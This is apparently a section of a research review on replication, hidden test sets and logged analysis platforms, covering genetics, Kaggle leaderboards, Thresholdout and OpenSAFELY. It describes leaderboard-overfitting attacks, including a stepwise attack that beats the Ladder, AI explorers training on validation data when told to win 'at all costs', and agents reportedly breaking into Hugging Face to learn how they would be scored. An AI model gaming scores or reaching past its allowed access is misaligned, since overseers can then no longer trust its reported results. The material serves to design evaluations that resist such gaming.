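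Palmer and Pe'er also found that papers in more prestigious journals replicated more associations than expected from their sample sizes. They take this as a sign of publication bias. If journals prefer studies whose replications succeed, the published replications are a selected sample.

### Splitting the sample or analysing it together

Splitting a sample reduces the chance of finding real effects. *Joint analysis is more efficient than replication-based analysis* (Skol and colleagues, 2006) studied designs that were common when reading DNA was expensive, in which researchers tested every variant in some participants and then only the most promising variants in the rest. The usual approach treated the second group as a replication and ignored the first group's data in the final decision. Joint analysis combines the data from both groups. *Methodological Issues in Multistage Genome-Wide Association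 Studies* (2010) explains that this is more powerful because it uses the strength of each association in the first group, not just whether it passed the cutoff.

The variant from the earlier example shows how large the difference is. Suppose researchers now have 20,000 people and want to test a million variants. Each design below gives at most 0.05 false positives on average.

| Design | Chance of finding the variant |
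|---|---|
| Test all variants in all 20,000 people at 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 58% |
| Test all variants in half the people at 10⁻⁴, then the survivors in both halves together at 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 44% |
| Test all variants in half the people at 10⁻⁴, then the survivors in the other half alone at 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 38% |
| Test all variants in half the people at 5 × 10⁻⁸, then the survivors in the other half at 0.05 | 7% |

The last design most resembles a discovery followed by a replication, and it misses the variant more than 90% of the time. The working group had warned against splitting one strong study into two weak ones, and NHGRI slides list joint or combined analysis as the preferred way to report a replication.

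Palmer and Pe'er reply that joint analysis raises the false-positive rate and leaves the effect estimates biased, because it includes the data that selected the variant. Whether the false-positive rate rises depends on the threshold. *Two-stage analyses of sequence variants in association with quantitative traits* notes that Skol and colleagues found that correcting for the original number of tests approximately preserves the overall error rate. The estimates do remain biased, though less so in larger samples. In the example, analysing all 20,000 people together would overestimate the effect by about 12%, compared with 47% in the first 10,000.

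Joint analysis also can't provide an independent check. If a laboratory read patients' DNA differently from healthy people's, or if the two groups had different ancestry, a false association could grow stronger as the sample grew. Another team's sample might expose the error. The correction for multiple testing works only because geneticists know roughly how many tests they ran. Analysts whose choices depend on the data, as in Gelman and Loken's "forking paths", don't know how many tests they could have run, so a separate sample is more useful to them.

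### When biobanks hold most of the participants

Replication samples became harder to find as discovery samples grew. The first published genome-wide association study, in 2005, compared 96 patients with 50 controls. By 2018 one study had more than a million participants, and few other samples were large enough to check its smaller effects.

Huffman compares two 2018 papers that used the UK Biobank to study how people's heart rates respond to exercise. Ramirez and colleagues split the data into about 40,000 people for discovery and 27,000 for replication. Verweij and colleagues used all their data, 58,818 people after quality checks, for discovery and did no replication. No outside dataset of a reasonable size existed, because few genetic studies include an exercise test.

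Splitting the sample caused Ramirez and colleagues to miss many associations. Only half of the associations that reached 5 × 10⁻⁸ in their combined data did so in the discovery group, and many did not meet even the 10⁻⁶ cutoff for entering the replication. The missed associations included two genes, ACHE and CHRM2, that an independent dataset had already linked to resting heart rate.

The split also provided a weaker check than an outside sample would have. UK Biobank staff had collected and processed both parts in the same way, so any fault in the measurements would affect both. Ramirez and colleagues held both parts themselves and analysed them together as well as separately, so the replication data were not sequestered.

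Huffman argues that journals should no longer always require statistical replication for common variants when the discovery sample is this large. Until suitable replication samples exist, other evidence could support a finding, such as the variant's effect on a nearby gene's activity or its link to related traits. Huffman calls this an "interim silver standard". Always requiring replication also penalises research on people of non-European descent, for whom few replication samples exist.

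But biological evidence is easier to cherry-pick than a p-value from a second sample. The working group had warned of the temptation to invent a credible biological explanation after seeing a result, and candidate genes had credible explanations too.

Replication practice now varies. *Exploring beyond diagnoses in electronic health records to improve discovery* reviews studies that test a genetic variant against hundreds of diagnoses. Researchers typically replicate the results in a different group from the same biobank or in another biobank. When they have neither, some review the literature or pool existing data instead.

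### What each change contributed

Geneticists adopted the strict threshold, larger samples and replication within a few years of one another, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects. *The case for launch of an international DNA-based birth cohort study* credits large samples and rigorous statistics together. Arithmetic gives a rough idea of what each would have done alone.

The strict threshold would have prevented most false positives in candidate-gene research, but it would also have excluded nearly all true associations. Detecting the strongest depression variant 80% of the time at 5 × 10⁻⁸ takes about 172,000 people. Larger samples make it possible to detect real effects at this threshold, but they don't reduce false positives by themselves. A study of a million people that used the 5% threshold would still produce about 50,000 false positives in a million tests.

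If researchers then tested those 50,000 in a second sample at the 5% level, about 1,250 would pass by chance with an effect in the same direction. Replication alone therefore leaves many false findings after a large search. A threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ in the first sample lets very few chance findings through, so the main reasons to replicate are then to catch errors in the data and to get an unbiased estimate of the effect.

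The two heart-rate papers come closest to a direct comparison, since one required replication and the other didn't. Huffman reports that the two papers' findings overlapped substantially. The comparison is imperfect because the teams defined recovery differently and only one adjusted for resting heart rate. Verweij and colleagues also used a stricter threshold, 8.3 × 10⁻⁹, to allow for the number of heart-rate measures they tested.

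Testing the whole genome also meant that researchers no longer chose which gene to report on, though they still choose the trait and how to define it, as the heart-rate teams did. Huffman is more cautious about rare variants, for which researchers have not settled on a threshold and replication samples are especially hard to find. Huffman fears that looser standards there could bring back the false positives of the candidate-gene era.

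## Test data held by a third party

The team that split the UK Biobank for its heart-rate study held both halves, so only its own restraint kept it from using the second half in the search. In other fields, someone outside the analysis holds the test data. This separation matters more when an AI agent does the searching, because an agent that can open a file can read it thousands of times without mentioning it in its report.

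### Who holds what

Machine-learning competitions make the most use of hidden data. On Kaggle, the best-known platform, an organiser gives participants training data with the answers and test data without them. Participants submit predictions for the whole test set. Kaggle scores them on a random part of it and immediately posts the results on a public leaderboard. It keeps the scores on the rest, the private set, secret until the deadline and uses them to pick the winner. According to *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of the platform's first 15 years, the private set is meant to stop participants from tuning their models to the public scores.

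Biomedical researchers run similar contests through DREAM, a consortium that had organised more than 35 of them by 2016. Its hidden test sets are often harder to replace than Kaggle's. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) point out in *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* that many of the datasets come from clinical trials or large groups of patients and are hard to collect again.

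Social scientists borrowed the format for the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams used a long-running survey of American families to predict six outcomes when the children were 15, such as school grades and eviction. The organisers withheld the outcomes for half the families. The best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple model with four variables. Researchers who test on their own data can easily avoid disappointing results like this.

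The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC) publishes most of the scans that hospitals send it and keeps the rest in a sequestered collection for testing AI software. Companies that seek FDA approval more often hold their own test images. The agency's 2012 guidance on software that marks suspicious areas in scans lets them reuse those images under certain conditions. A company should draw each test set at random from a larger pool that grows over time, limit how often it uses any one image, keep its developers away from the images and log every access. The team that holds the images should release only summary results.

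The Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) project is a form of data escrow for trial records. Johnson & Johnson has given it the authority to decide which outside researchers may use data from the company's trials. Applicants submit a proposal, which YODA publishes. This stops a company from refusing its critics access and leaves a dated record of what each team planned to do. But approved researchers see all the records they asked for, so they can still search the data for a striking result.

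In 2017 the economists Marcel Fafchamps and Julien Labonne proposed that researchers send their dataset to an independent third party, which would return a random half. The researchers would explore that half freely and write their paper based on it. Once a journal had accepted the paper, the same analysis would be run on the other half, and the journal would publish those results.

| Arrangement | Who controls the data | What analysts see | What analysts learn about the hidden part |
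|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | The platform | Training data, and test data without answers | Public scores during the contest, private scores at the end |
| DREAM, Fragile Families Challenge | The organisers | Training data, and test data without answers | Leaderboard scores, then one final score |
| MIDRC | The center | The public scans | How their software performed |
| YODA | YODA, on the company's behalf | All records for an approved proposal | Nothing is hidden |
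| Fafchamps and Labonne's proposal | An independent third party | A random half | Results after a journal accepts the paper |

Geneticists found that splitting a dataset makes real effects harder to detect. A study with an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level has only about a 51% chance with half the participants. If the researchers instead listed 20 hypotheses in advance and corrected for testing all of them, they would have about a 41% chance of detecting each real effect of that size with the full sample. The split therefore helps only if the first half points to the right hypothesis. In 2017, Michael Anderson and Jeremy Magruder worked out a better design. When all the hypotheses are equally promising, it makes about 90% of the discoveries that the best possible pre-analysis plan would make. When some are more promising than others, they recommend that researchers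 preregister the hypotheses they care most about and use the split to look for others.

### How a hidden set wears out

A hidden set loses some of its value each time an analyst changes her analysis because of a score from it.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst reusing a holdout set in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random measurements and a random yes-or-no label, and split them into a training half and a holdout half. The analyst looked for measurements that correlated with the label. To be careful, she kept only those whose correlation had the same sign in both halves and was large enough in each, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. No classifier can be right more than 50% of the time on such data, but hers scored over 63% on the holdout, even though she had never trained on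 it and had used it only to check one measurement at a time.

A contestant can cheat on a leaderboard without any data. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack in which a contestant submits random guesses, keeps those that score better than 50%, and then submits their majority vote. Each kept guess agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With n hidden answers and k submissions, the false improvement grows roughly as √(k/n). With 4,000 answers and 1,000 random submissions, the leaderboard would show an error rate of about 39% for a method whose true error rate is 50%.

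Organisers usually respond by limiting submissions and rounding scores. Rounding does little if it is too fine. When Blum and Hardt wrote, Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, although chance alone moves a score on 4,000 answers by almost a percentage point. Limiting submissions works better, but it also restricts honest participants. Even without an attack, repeated scoring gradually reveals information about the test data. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of ARC Prize, a contest in solving abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, and they acknowledged this risk.

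### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout, an algorithm that answers many questions about a hidden set while revealing very little about it. A question is a function φ that gives each record a value between 0 and 1, for example 1 if a classifier labels the record correctly and 0 if not. The average of φ is then the classifier's accuracy.

1. The holder of the data chooses a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B. The algorithm adds random noise of scale 2σ to T, which gives a blurred threshold T̂.
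2. The analyst submits φ. The algorithm calculates its average on the training data, E_t[φ], and on the holdout, E_h[φ].
3. It draws new noise η of scale 4σ and checks whether |E_h[φ] − E_t[φ]| is greater than T̂ + η.
4. If the gap is no greater than that, it returns E_t[φ], the training average.
5. If the gap is greater, it returns E_h[φ] + ξ, the holdout average with noise ξ of scale σ. It then reduces B by one and blurs T again.
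6. When B reaches zero, it stops answering.

In step 4 the analyst gets a number she could have calculated herself, and learns only that it roughly holds on the hidden data. She learns more only when her analysis has overfitted the training data, and the noise then hides how much any single record contributed. Privacy researchers developed this property, called differential privacy, to protect individuals in published statistics, but it also keeps an analyst from fitting her next question to particular hidden records.

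The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of overfitted questions grows more slowly than the square of that size. The formula in the proof is far too cautious to use directly. It would require about 17 million hidden records to answer 1,000 questions to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence and a budget of 10 overfitted questions. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiment, with a threshold of 0.04 and 10,000 hidden records, and the false 63% accuracy disappeared. When they made 20 of the measurements weakly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

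They also describe a simpler tool, SparseValidate, which answers any yes-or-no question about the hidden data and stops answering after a fixed number of yeses. It suits significance tests well. Suppose an agent may ask up to 20 times whether a result is significant on the hidden data, and the tool stops at the first yes. Every answer before the last must then be a no, so the sequence of tests is in effect fixed in advance. If each test uses a threshold of 0.05/20, the chance of any false yes is at most 5%, even though the agent chooses each test after seeing the previous answer. Allowing more yeses weakens the guarantee quickly, because the agent can then follow many more paths. With three allowed, the bound on the chance of a false yes on the twentieth question is 1,351 times higher than for a test fixed in advance.

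### The Ladder rule

A competition needs less than this, since a leaderboard has to be right only about the best score so far. Blum and Hardt's rule, the Ladder, releases a new score only when it is clearly better than the last one released. If R_S(f_t) is the error of submission t on the hidden data and η is a chosen step size, the released score R_t is

R_t = R_S(f_t), rounded to the nearest multiple of η, if R_S(f_t) < R_{t−1} − η; otherwise R_t = R_{t−1}.

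A participant whose submission is worse or only slightly better sees her old score again and can't tell how close she came. Each real improvement makes the next one harder to reach by luck. With k submissions and n test examples, the largest error on the leaderboard grows at most as the cube root of log(k)/n, so even a huge number of submissions adds little error. Another version doesn't need a chosen step size, because it releases a new score only if the improvement is larger than random variation would usually produce.

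When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality through the Ladder, the rankings barely changed. This shows that the rule doesn't distort the results of an honest contest, but not that it prevents overfitting, since this contest had hardly any.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues found a way around the Ladder. Because it reveals which submission caused the last improvement, an attacker can submit models with one variable each, keep the variable that produced the last improvement, try adding each of the others to it, and repeat. They tested this on 120 simulated records, about 40 of which were used for the leaderboard scores, with 1,000 variables unrelated to the outcome. After ten rounds the leaderboard showed a prediction error of about 0.4, when the true value was about 1. They propose releasing an average over random resamples of the hidden data instead of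 the exact score, which held up better in their tests.

The attack takes nearly 10,000 submissions, too many for most people but not for an AI agent. Opening more accounts also helps an attacker. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of hidden data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. Anyone who runs many copies of an agent should therefore give them one shared submission limit.

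### Overfitting in real competitions

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined how much hidden test sets become less reliable with repeated use in practice. It compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. If participants had overfitted to the public part of the test data, their public scores would have kept rising while their private scores stalled.

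"A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning" (Roelofs et al., 2019) found little sign that Kaggle competitors overfit to the public test data, on which they could see their scores during a competition. In all but one of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, scores on the private test data, which Kaggle withheld until the end, rose in step with public ones. Among the top 10% of submissions in the four largest of these competitions, public and private accuracy differed by at most about one percentage point. The difference was often larger than chance would explain, so some overfitting may have happened, but it was too small to mislead anyone about which models were good.

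*Kaggle Chronicles* is more pessimistic and describes public scores as easy to overfit. Its examples are the competitions with the largest gaps, however, so they show what can happen rather than the usual result, which Roelofs and colleagues report. Blum and Hardt offer an explanation for the usual result. A participant who uses the leaderboard only to check whether her new model clearly beats her old one is in effect already following the Ladder rule.

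These results may not apply to research data, mainly because Kaggle's test sets are large. The most popular of these competitions had 249,344 public test records, so chance could move an accuracy score by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Roelofs and colleagues treated three competitions as outliers because their public and private scores differed for reasons in the data. One of these had 90 public test records, and another had about 4,000 brain recordings from seven people. Many studies in medicine and psychology are more like these outliers than a typical Kaggle contest. Roelofs and colleagues also measured accuracy, whereas a researcher needs only a little luck to get a p-value below 0.05.

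### Agents judged on data outside the loop

Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research for Materials*, tested whether an agent's choices hold up on data it never sees. They gave an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro ten prediction tasks, such as estimating a crystal's stiffness, from Matbench, a public materials science benchmark. In each of seven campaigns, the agent could change only one part of the method: the input variables, the model, the encoding of the chemical elements or the training data. It made about 100 attempts per campaign, 701 in all. After each attempt, it saw an average score from five splits of the training data.

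The researchers then froze the best code from each campaign with a hash, and a separate program scored it once on the outer holdout. The agent's code received the holdout's inputs, but only the scoring program could read the answers. On nine of the ten tasks, the change that had looked best during the search was also best on the holdout. Chance alone would have produced about 2.3 matches.

The exception was a task on very thin materials, with only 128 holdout cases. The agent's new input variables had cut the average error from 42.85 to 38.79 during the search, but on the holdout their error was slightly higher than the starting method's (26.11 against 25.53). A change to the encoding of the elements had also seemed to improve predictions, by 1.4% across six tasks, but it made them 3.0% worse on the holdout.

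Ning and colleagues then combined the best input variables with the best model, which raised the average improvement on those six tasks from 19.0% to 26.3%. They decided to try this after seeing the holdout results and measured it on the same holdout, so the 26.3% figure doesn't come from untouched data. The effects are so large that one extra look can't have biased the figure much.

The main limitation is that there were many real improvements to find. Some changes cut errors by almost half, and improvements that large hold up even after a lot of careless searching. False findings are a bigger danger when the data contain no effect, as in the simulated trial by Gunsilius and colleagues. In that trial, GPT-6-Luna's finished programs rarely gave a significant result on fresh data, so a third party holding a second sample could have exposed nearly all of the model's false findings with one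 test each.

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) limited how much information about the hidden validation data could pass from one agent to another. An explorer agent, running on Claude Opus, improved a machine-learning model by checking its scores on a validation set. A second agent summarised the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A third agent, the reproducer, had to rebuild the model from this summary and the training data, without seeing the validation set or the explorer's code. If the explorer's success had come from quirks of the validation data, 32 tokens would have been too few to describe them.

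Across eight datasets, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's performance, or beat it, at 38 of 41 points. Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the method fail by giving explorers the validation data and telling them to maximise validation performance "at all costs". Some trained directly on the validation examples. At 38 of 102 points, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on a further hidden set. Reproducers working from 128-token summaries failed to match the explorer at each of those 38 points, but at only 6 of the other 64.

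They also tried a stricter Ladder, which told the explorer only whether each model had beaten the best so far. The explorer did as well as with full scores on all eight datasets, or slightly better. Since so few histories of yes and no are possible, the true accuracy of the model at the j-th improvement must lie, with high probability, within

ε_j = √( ln(2N_j/δ_j) / 2n )

of its validation accuracy. Here n is the number of validation records, δ_j is the accepted chance of error, and N_j is the number of ways in which the first j improvements could fall among the permitted questions. With 5,000 records, 50 questions and up to seven improvements, the margin is 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the last. The equivalent guarantee for short summaries is much weaker. A 32-token message in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would leave a margin of about 20 points, so the evidence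 for that method is mostly the experiments.

Short summaries are unlikely to help against p-hacking. Specifying which of 20 analyses gave the luckiest result takes less than five bits of information, and one token can carry about 16. A summary such as "teenagers only, without managers" is enough to pass on a false finding. An agent that repeats the analysis on the same data will get the same significant result, so it would need different data to notice the problem.

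Researchers are also starting to include hidden test sets in the environments where they train and test agents. In *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists*, Lu, Konan and Liu (2026) had AI systems turn 1,000 published machine-learning papers into research tasks, each with a visible evaluation set and a hidden one. However, their leaderboard averages the two, so a gain on the visible set alone can still raise an agent's rank.

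### Data that the model already knows

A third party can keep a test file from an agent but can't remove what the underlying model learned in training. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, report that every major language model they tested had learned the contents of standard Kaggle test sets in detail. Nearly all of these researchers worked at Kaggle and were arguing for competitions like its own, but this finding doesn't make the company look good.

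Memorised findings can do as much harm as memorised records. Suppose a researcher gives an agent half of a well-known survey and locks the other half away. If the model's training data included papers based on the whole survey, the agent may propose an association reported in them. The locked half helped to produce that association, so testing on it will probably confirm the association even if it was a fluke and the agent never opened the hidden file.

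Bertran and colleagues accept that a model's memory of its training data could bypass both of their restrictions. They think this did not happen in their study, because the explorers improved gradually and the reproducers did badly when the summaries became very short. They suggest using data collected after the model's training ended. Ning and colleagues took their tasks from a benchmark published in 2020, so the tasks may have been in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training data.

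Sculley and colleagues recommend treating test data as leaked once someone has posted them online or sent them to a model over the internet. They accept that this makes results harder to reproduce, because other researchers can't repeat a test on data they aren't allowed to see. A third party could reduce this problem by keeping the hidden records for later checks and running the finished analysis itself, without passing the records through a language model.

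### Access to the scorer

An agent may also search for the hidden answers, or for the program that checks its work against them. During a test, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their work would be scored.

Bertran and colleagues left the validation files out of the agent's workspace, rather than relying on instructions to keep it away from them, and let it reach them only through a program that returned a score. The test inputs can also give away the answers. Sculley and colleagues describe a Kaggle contest on detecting radio signals from space in which the organisers had processed the files one class at a time, so the timestamps revealed each file's class. The organisers had also stored the false signals they added at a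 different numerical precision from the background, which was enough to identify them. In a contest on predicting earthquakes, a few teams found and used a research paper that described the hidden test data. An agent with internet access could find such a paper much faster.

### Errors that both halves share

A random split gives both halves of a dataset the same flaws, as in the UK Biobank. Sculley and colleagues list cases in which the scanner model was correlated with disease, and in which doctors had drawn circles around worrying skin lesions. Software that learns to recognise the scanner or the circle will do just as well on a hidden half from the same hospitals. If healthier people are more likely to take vitamin D, a hidden half of the survey will also show that people who take it are healthier, even if the vitamin has no effect. Splitting by person at least prevents anyone from appearing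 in both halves, which matters for datasets like the brain recordings from seven people.

A hidden half of the data also can't support claims about people or places outside the sample. Card and Krueger's restaurants were all in New Jersey and Pennsylvania in the early 1990s, so a hidden half of them would show only whether a result holds for similar restaurants there at that time. Roelofs and colleagues didn't study such changes of population, so their reassuring results don't cover them.

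In *AutoDataBench* (2026), a test of how well agents choose training data, the agent gets scores on the task it is trying to improve, while the organisers hold back a second evaluation with data from a different distribution. For a study of people, the equivalent would be a hidden sample from another hospital, country or year. Collecting that sample would cost far more than setting aside half of an existing file.

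## OpenSAFELY and other platforms that log every analysis

A hidden sample can expose a false finding, but it doesn't show how many analyses the researcher tried first. An organisation that holds the whole dataset can report that number if it requires analysts to run all their code through its system and records each run.

Researchers often use health records through a trusted research environment, a secure platform on which they analyse sensitive data without taking a copy away. In a typical one, they log in to a remote desktop and work directly on the dataset (Nab, Schaffer and colleagues, *OpenSAFELY*, 2024). OpenSAFELY is stricter. Researchers send in code and see only its results, and a public website lists every run. The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford built the platform during the COVID-19 pandemic to analyse family doctors' (GP) records in England. Ben Goldacre, who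 directs the institute, was also the lead author of the COMPare study of outcome switching.

### One study, from application to publication

OpenPREGnosis, a University of Manchester study, aims to develop an open algorithm for identifying pregnancies and their outcomes in GP records. It is number 196 in *Projects*, OpenSAFELY's public list of approved studies. Applications go to NHS England, which controls the data. For projects on that list, NHS England checked that the work was relevant to the pandemic and, if it was research, that an ethics committee had approved it.

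Once they have approval, researchers write their code away from the patient records. They define the patients and variables they need in ehrQL, the platform's query language, and use R, Python or Stata for the statistics. They test the code on dummy data from OpenSAFELY, which are randomly generated records with the same structure as the real ones. Because these records contain no real relationships, nobody can use them to find out which version of an analysis gives the most striking result.

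The researchers then submit the code through the jobs site. Software copies the chosen version of the code into the data centre of the company that stores the GP records, runs it there and saves the output. On 12 June 2026, a researcher on OpenPREGnosis submitted job request 26287, which failed. The same researcher's request 26291 started less than two and a half hours later and succeeded. Anyone can see both requests on the home page of OpenSAFELY's jobs site.

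Successful jobs produce tables and graphs, which the researchers view inside the secure environment with a tool called Airlock. They may then change the code and run more jobs, as the Bennett Institute's *Introducing Airlock* (2025) explains. To take a result out, they must request its release, and at least two trained people check it by hand. The checkers look for anything that could identify a patient and make sure the output fits the approved purpose, but they don't check whether the researchers picked it from many others.

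Publishing a paper requires further approval under OpenSAFELY's *Publication of results policy* of March 2026. Two members of the Bennett Institute review the paper, and the Department of Health and Social Care then decides whether to approve publication. The study's leader must respond to the reviewers but can decline their suggestions. The team must also make its code public when the paper comes out or within 12 months of running it on patient data, whichever is earlier.

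### What the public can see

| Record | Who can read it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Approved project and the names of its researchers | Anyone | From approval |
| Each job request, with its user, time and outcome | Anyone | When it runs |
| The code | Anyone | On publication, or within 12 months of running on patient data |
| Results and error messages inside the secure environment | Researchers on the project and platform staff | When the job finishes |
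| Results that pass the output check | Members of the project and close collaborators | After release |
| Published results | Anyone | After approval for publication |

Each log entry also gives the hash of the code version that ran. According to OpenSAFELY's *Platform news*, entries since February 2024 have included a link that shows what changed since the previous run. When the code is public, readers can therefore follow an analysis through all its versions, including those the paper leaves out.

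The Bennett Institute's *How OpenSAFELY makes reproducible research easier* (2024) describes the site as a public log of every line of code that anyone runs on real data. Each run appears in the log immediately, but a team can keep its code private until the deadline, so the public may at first see only that a run took place.

The results are a bigger gap. Researchers choose which outputs to release, and *Jobs site*, a guide for OpenSAFELY users, explains that they can publish only the latest version of their files on that site. Suppose a team finds no significant effect in a regression for all adults, then finds one for women under 40, and releases only the second result. A careful reader could find both analyses in the code but not the first result. To see it, she would have to rerun the analysis in her own approved project, and her numbers might still differ slightly because one of the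 two companies that store the records rebuilds its database every week.

The log is also a poor measure of how many tests a team ran. OpenSAFELY's *Logs* list eight requests between 8 and 16 June 2026 from a study of how winter pressures affect GP care, containing 52 jobs, of which 48 finished. The team may have made the extra requests to fix errors, add data or try another analysis, and an outsider can't tell which without reading the code. One job can also run a single regression or several hundred, so anyone correcting for multiple testing would have to count the tests in the code.

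Still, this log is harder to evade than most. The researchers have no copy of the records, so they can't try analyses on a laptop and log only the good one. They can't look at the data without running a job, so the log would include the researcher's glance at the data in Gelman and Loken's maths-test example. But it would not show that the researcher had been ready to test the women instead.

OpenSAFELY also requires a team that retires a project to give its reasons and a brief report summarising any results. The report can leave out a lot, but the project stays on the public list, so outsiders at least know that the study existed.

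### Scale, and the extension beyond COVID-19

Nab and colleagues wrote in 2024 that OpenSAFELY covered the GP records of more than 99% of England's population. Okafor (2025), in *Understanding ehrQL Feature Usage in OpenSAFELY for Health Research*, puts the number of patients at over 58 million. *Projects* listed studies up to number 205 in May 2026, and job request numbers had passed 26,300 by mid-June. If the numbers run consecutively, that is about 128 requests per project, though some are for the platform's own maintenance. By contrast, Nab and colleagues cite an analysis finding that fewer than 0.5% of medical and health papers make their code public.

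Two companies, TPP and EMIS (now Optum), hold the records, and researchers have not always been able to use both sets. OpenSAFELY closed temporarily in July 2024 while NHS England settled how to handle patients' opt-outs and its agreements with the companies. The TPP part reopened that August, but the EMIS part took longer. Every request in the June 2026 log of the institute's own users ran at TPP.

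Until 2026, researchers could use the platform only for questions related to COVID-19. The Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY news* (2026) announced that they could now apply to study any other question that GP records can answer, at a charge of £25,000 per project. Applications closed on 30 April, and NHS England's *How to access the OpenSAFELY Analytics Platform* describes the extension as a pilot that will run until 31 March 2027. NHS England's *PAG minutes 23rd June 2026* (2026) record that an advisory group supported one of the first proposals, in which Health Data Research UK, a national research institute, would test whether eligibility for the shingles vaccine affects how many people develop dementia.

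The extension should also make the log more useful for studying selective reporting. Many earlier projects only described how doctors record things such as prescriptions or migration status, so researchers had little reason to p-hack. Researchers studying whether a vaccine prevents dementia may want to confirm that it does.

### Other platforms

Other British platforms publish less about the analyses that researchers run on them.

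| Platform | What it asks for or announces | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSAFELY | Every run, with its code version | Anyone, though the code may come later |
| UK LLC | Code, derived data and documentation that researchers deposit | Future researchers |
| Our Future Health | Newly approved studies, every month | Anyone |
| UK Biobank | Details of researchers' public code accounts | UK Biobank |

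The UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration (UK LLC, 2023), which holds data from long-running population studies, requires researchers to deposit work that others can check and reuse, but they can meet this rule by depositing only the final analysis. Our Future Health, a health study with more than 2.8 million participants, announces each month which new studies are using its data, as in *7 new studies are accessing our data* (2026). The public can see which questions researchers are asking and could notice if a study never reported its results, but the announcements don't cover the analyses. These platforms may also keep internal logs of what users do, which staff could use to investigate misconduct but journal referees couldn't.

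UK Biobank's rule is instead meant to keep participants' data from being posted along with code. *Use of third-party code-sharing repositories* requires researchers to check that they haven't posted any, and from 30 April 2026 they must run an audit tool on new files before putting them on GitHub. Those who break the policy risk a permanent ban.

Nab and colleagues give a practical reason why public code is rare on such platforms. Researchers who write code next to the data may copy a patient's details or an unreleased result into it, so somebody has to check each script before it leaves the platform. OpenSAFELY avoids most of this work because researchers write and test code on dummy data. A platform that wants a public log would probably have to separate the code from the data first.

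### Whether public logs reduce selective reporting

The Bennett Institute's 2024 article claims that the public log "promotes clear, hypothesis-driven research and discourages data dredging" (p-hacking). It gives no measurements, and no published study seems to have tested the claim. Nab and colleagues make a good case that the platform improves reproducibility, meaning that someone who runs the same code on the same data gets the same numbers, but p-hacked results can be reproduced in the same way.

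A log might make researchers more careful because others can see what they did. It might also let readers catch selective reporting afterwards, but only if someone checks, and COMPare showed that few people compare a trial with its registration.

Software could help with the reading. Jamie Cummins of the University of Bern, writing for the Bennett Institute (2026), describes a prototype called CodeBot that checks whether the analyses described in a paper match the accompanying code. He says it performed well when he and his colleagues tried it on published OpenSAFELY studies, but he gives no figures. He also reports that another tool, RegCheck, was more than 90% accurate at detecting outcome switching in the COMPare trials. To detect selective reporting, CodeBot would need to compare the paper with every version of the code that the team ran, which OpenSAFELY's log makes possible.

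A first study could take the published OpenSAFELY papers that test a hypothesis, count the analyses in all the logged code, and calculate the share each paper reports. This would measure how much selective reporting happens on the platform. Testing whether the log reduces it would require a comparison group, such as papers on similar questions that used GP records without a public log. Researchers who choose an open platform may already be more careful, which is a problem that also weakens the comparisons of preregistered studies.

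A randomised trial would be better. NHS England could make the log public from the first run for half of new projects and only after publication for the rest, then compare how many analyses in each group went unreported. But the platform has approved only about 200 projects in six years. With 100 projects in each group, the trial would reliably detect only a large effect, such as a fall from 50% to 30% in the share of papers that omit a relevant analysis.

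### Letting AI agents use such platforms

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (July 2026), an essay based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, urges governments to make their data usable by AI agents. For sensitive data, it recommends access that protects privacy and allows auditing, and it names OpenSAFELY as a possible inspiration. It suggests that an agent could finish in days a data analysis that now takes years of doctoral work. The essay's case for OpenSAFELY is about safe access to data, but an agent that fast could also try years' worth of alternative analyses, so the platform's log of every analysis may matter as much as its privacy controls.

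An AI agent can't currently work freely on OpenSAFELY. OpenSAFELY's *Policies for Researchers* bar users from running large language models and many other machine-learning methods on the patient data without exceptional permission. The reasons include limited computing power, the difficulty of checking such models for private information, and the need to keep the public's trust. The ban applies to what runs on the records, so it doesn't obviously stop a researcher from asking an agent to write an ordinary regression and test it on dummy data.

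Other teams are trying a similar division of labour. *ClinQueryAgent* (Boyle, Dranfield and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that turn plain-language questions about a population's health into database queries. The agents can use powerful cloud models, but the patient data never leave the secure environment. The NHS body that plans care in Nottinghamshire is one of the organisations behind the system. In a guest article for DARE UK, researchers at University College London discuss AI models that run locally and prepare data for analysis. Lifebit, a company that sells research platforms, advertises "the world's first fully agentic TRE" (trusted research environment) and calls it auditable. None of these projects appears to test whether a log reduces false findings.

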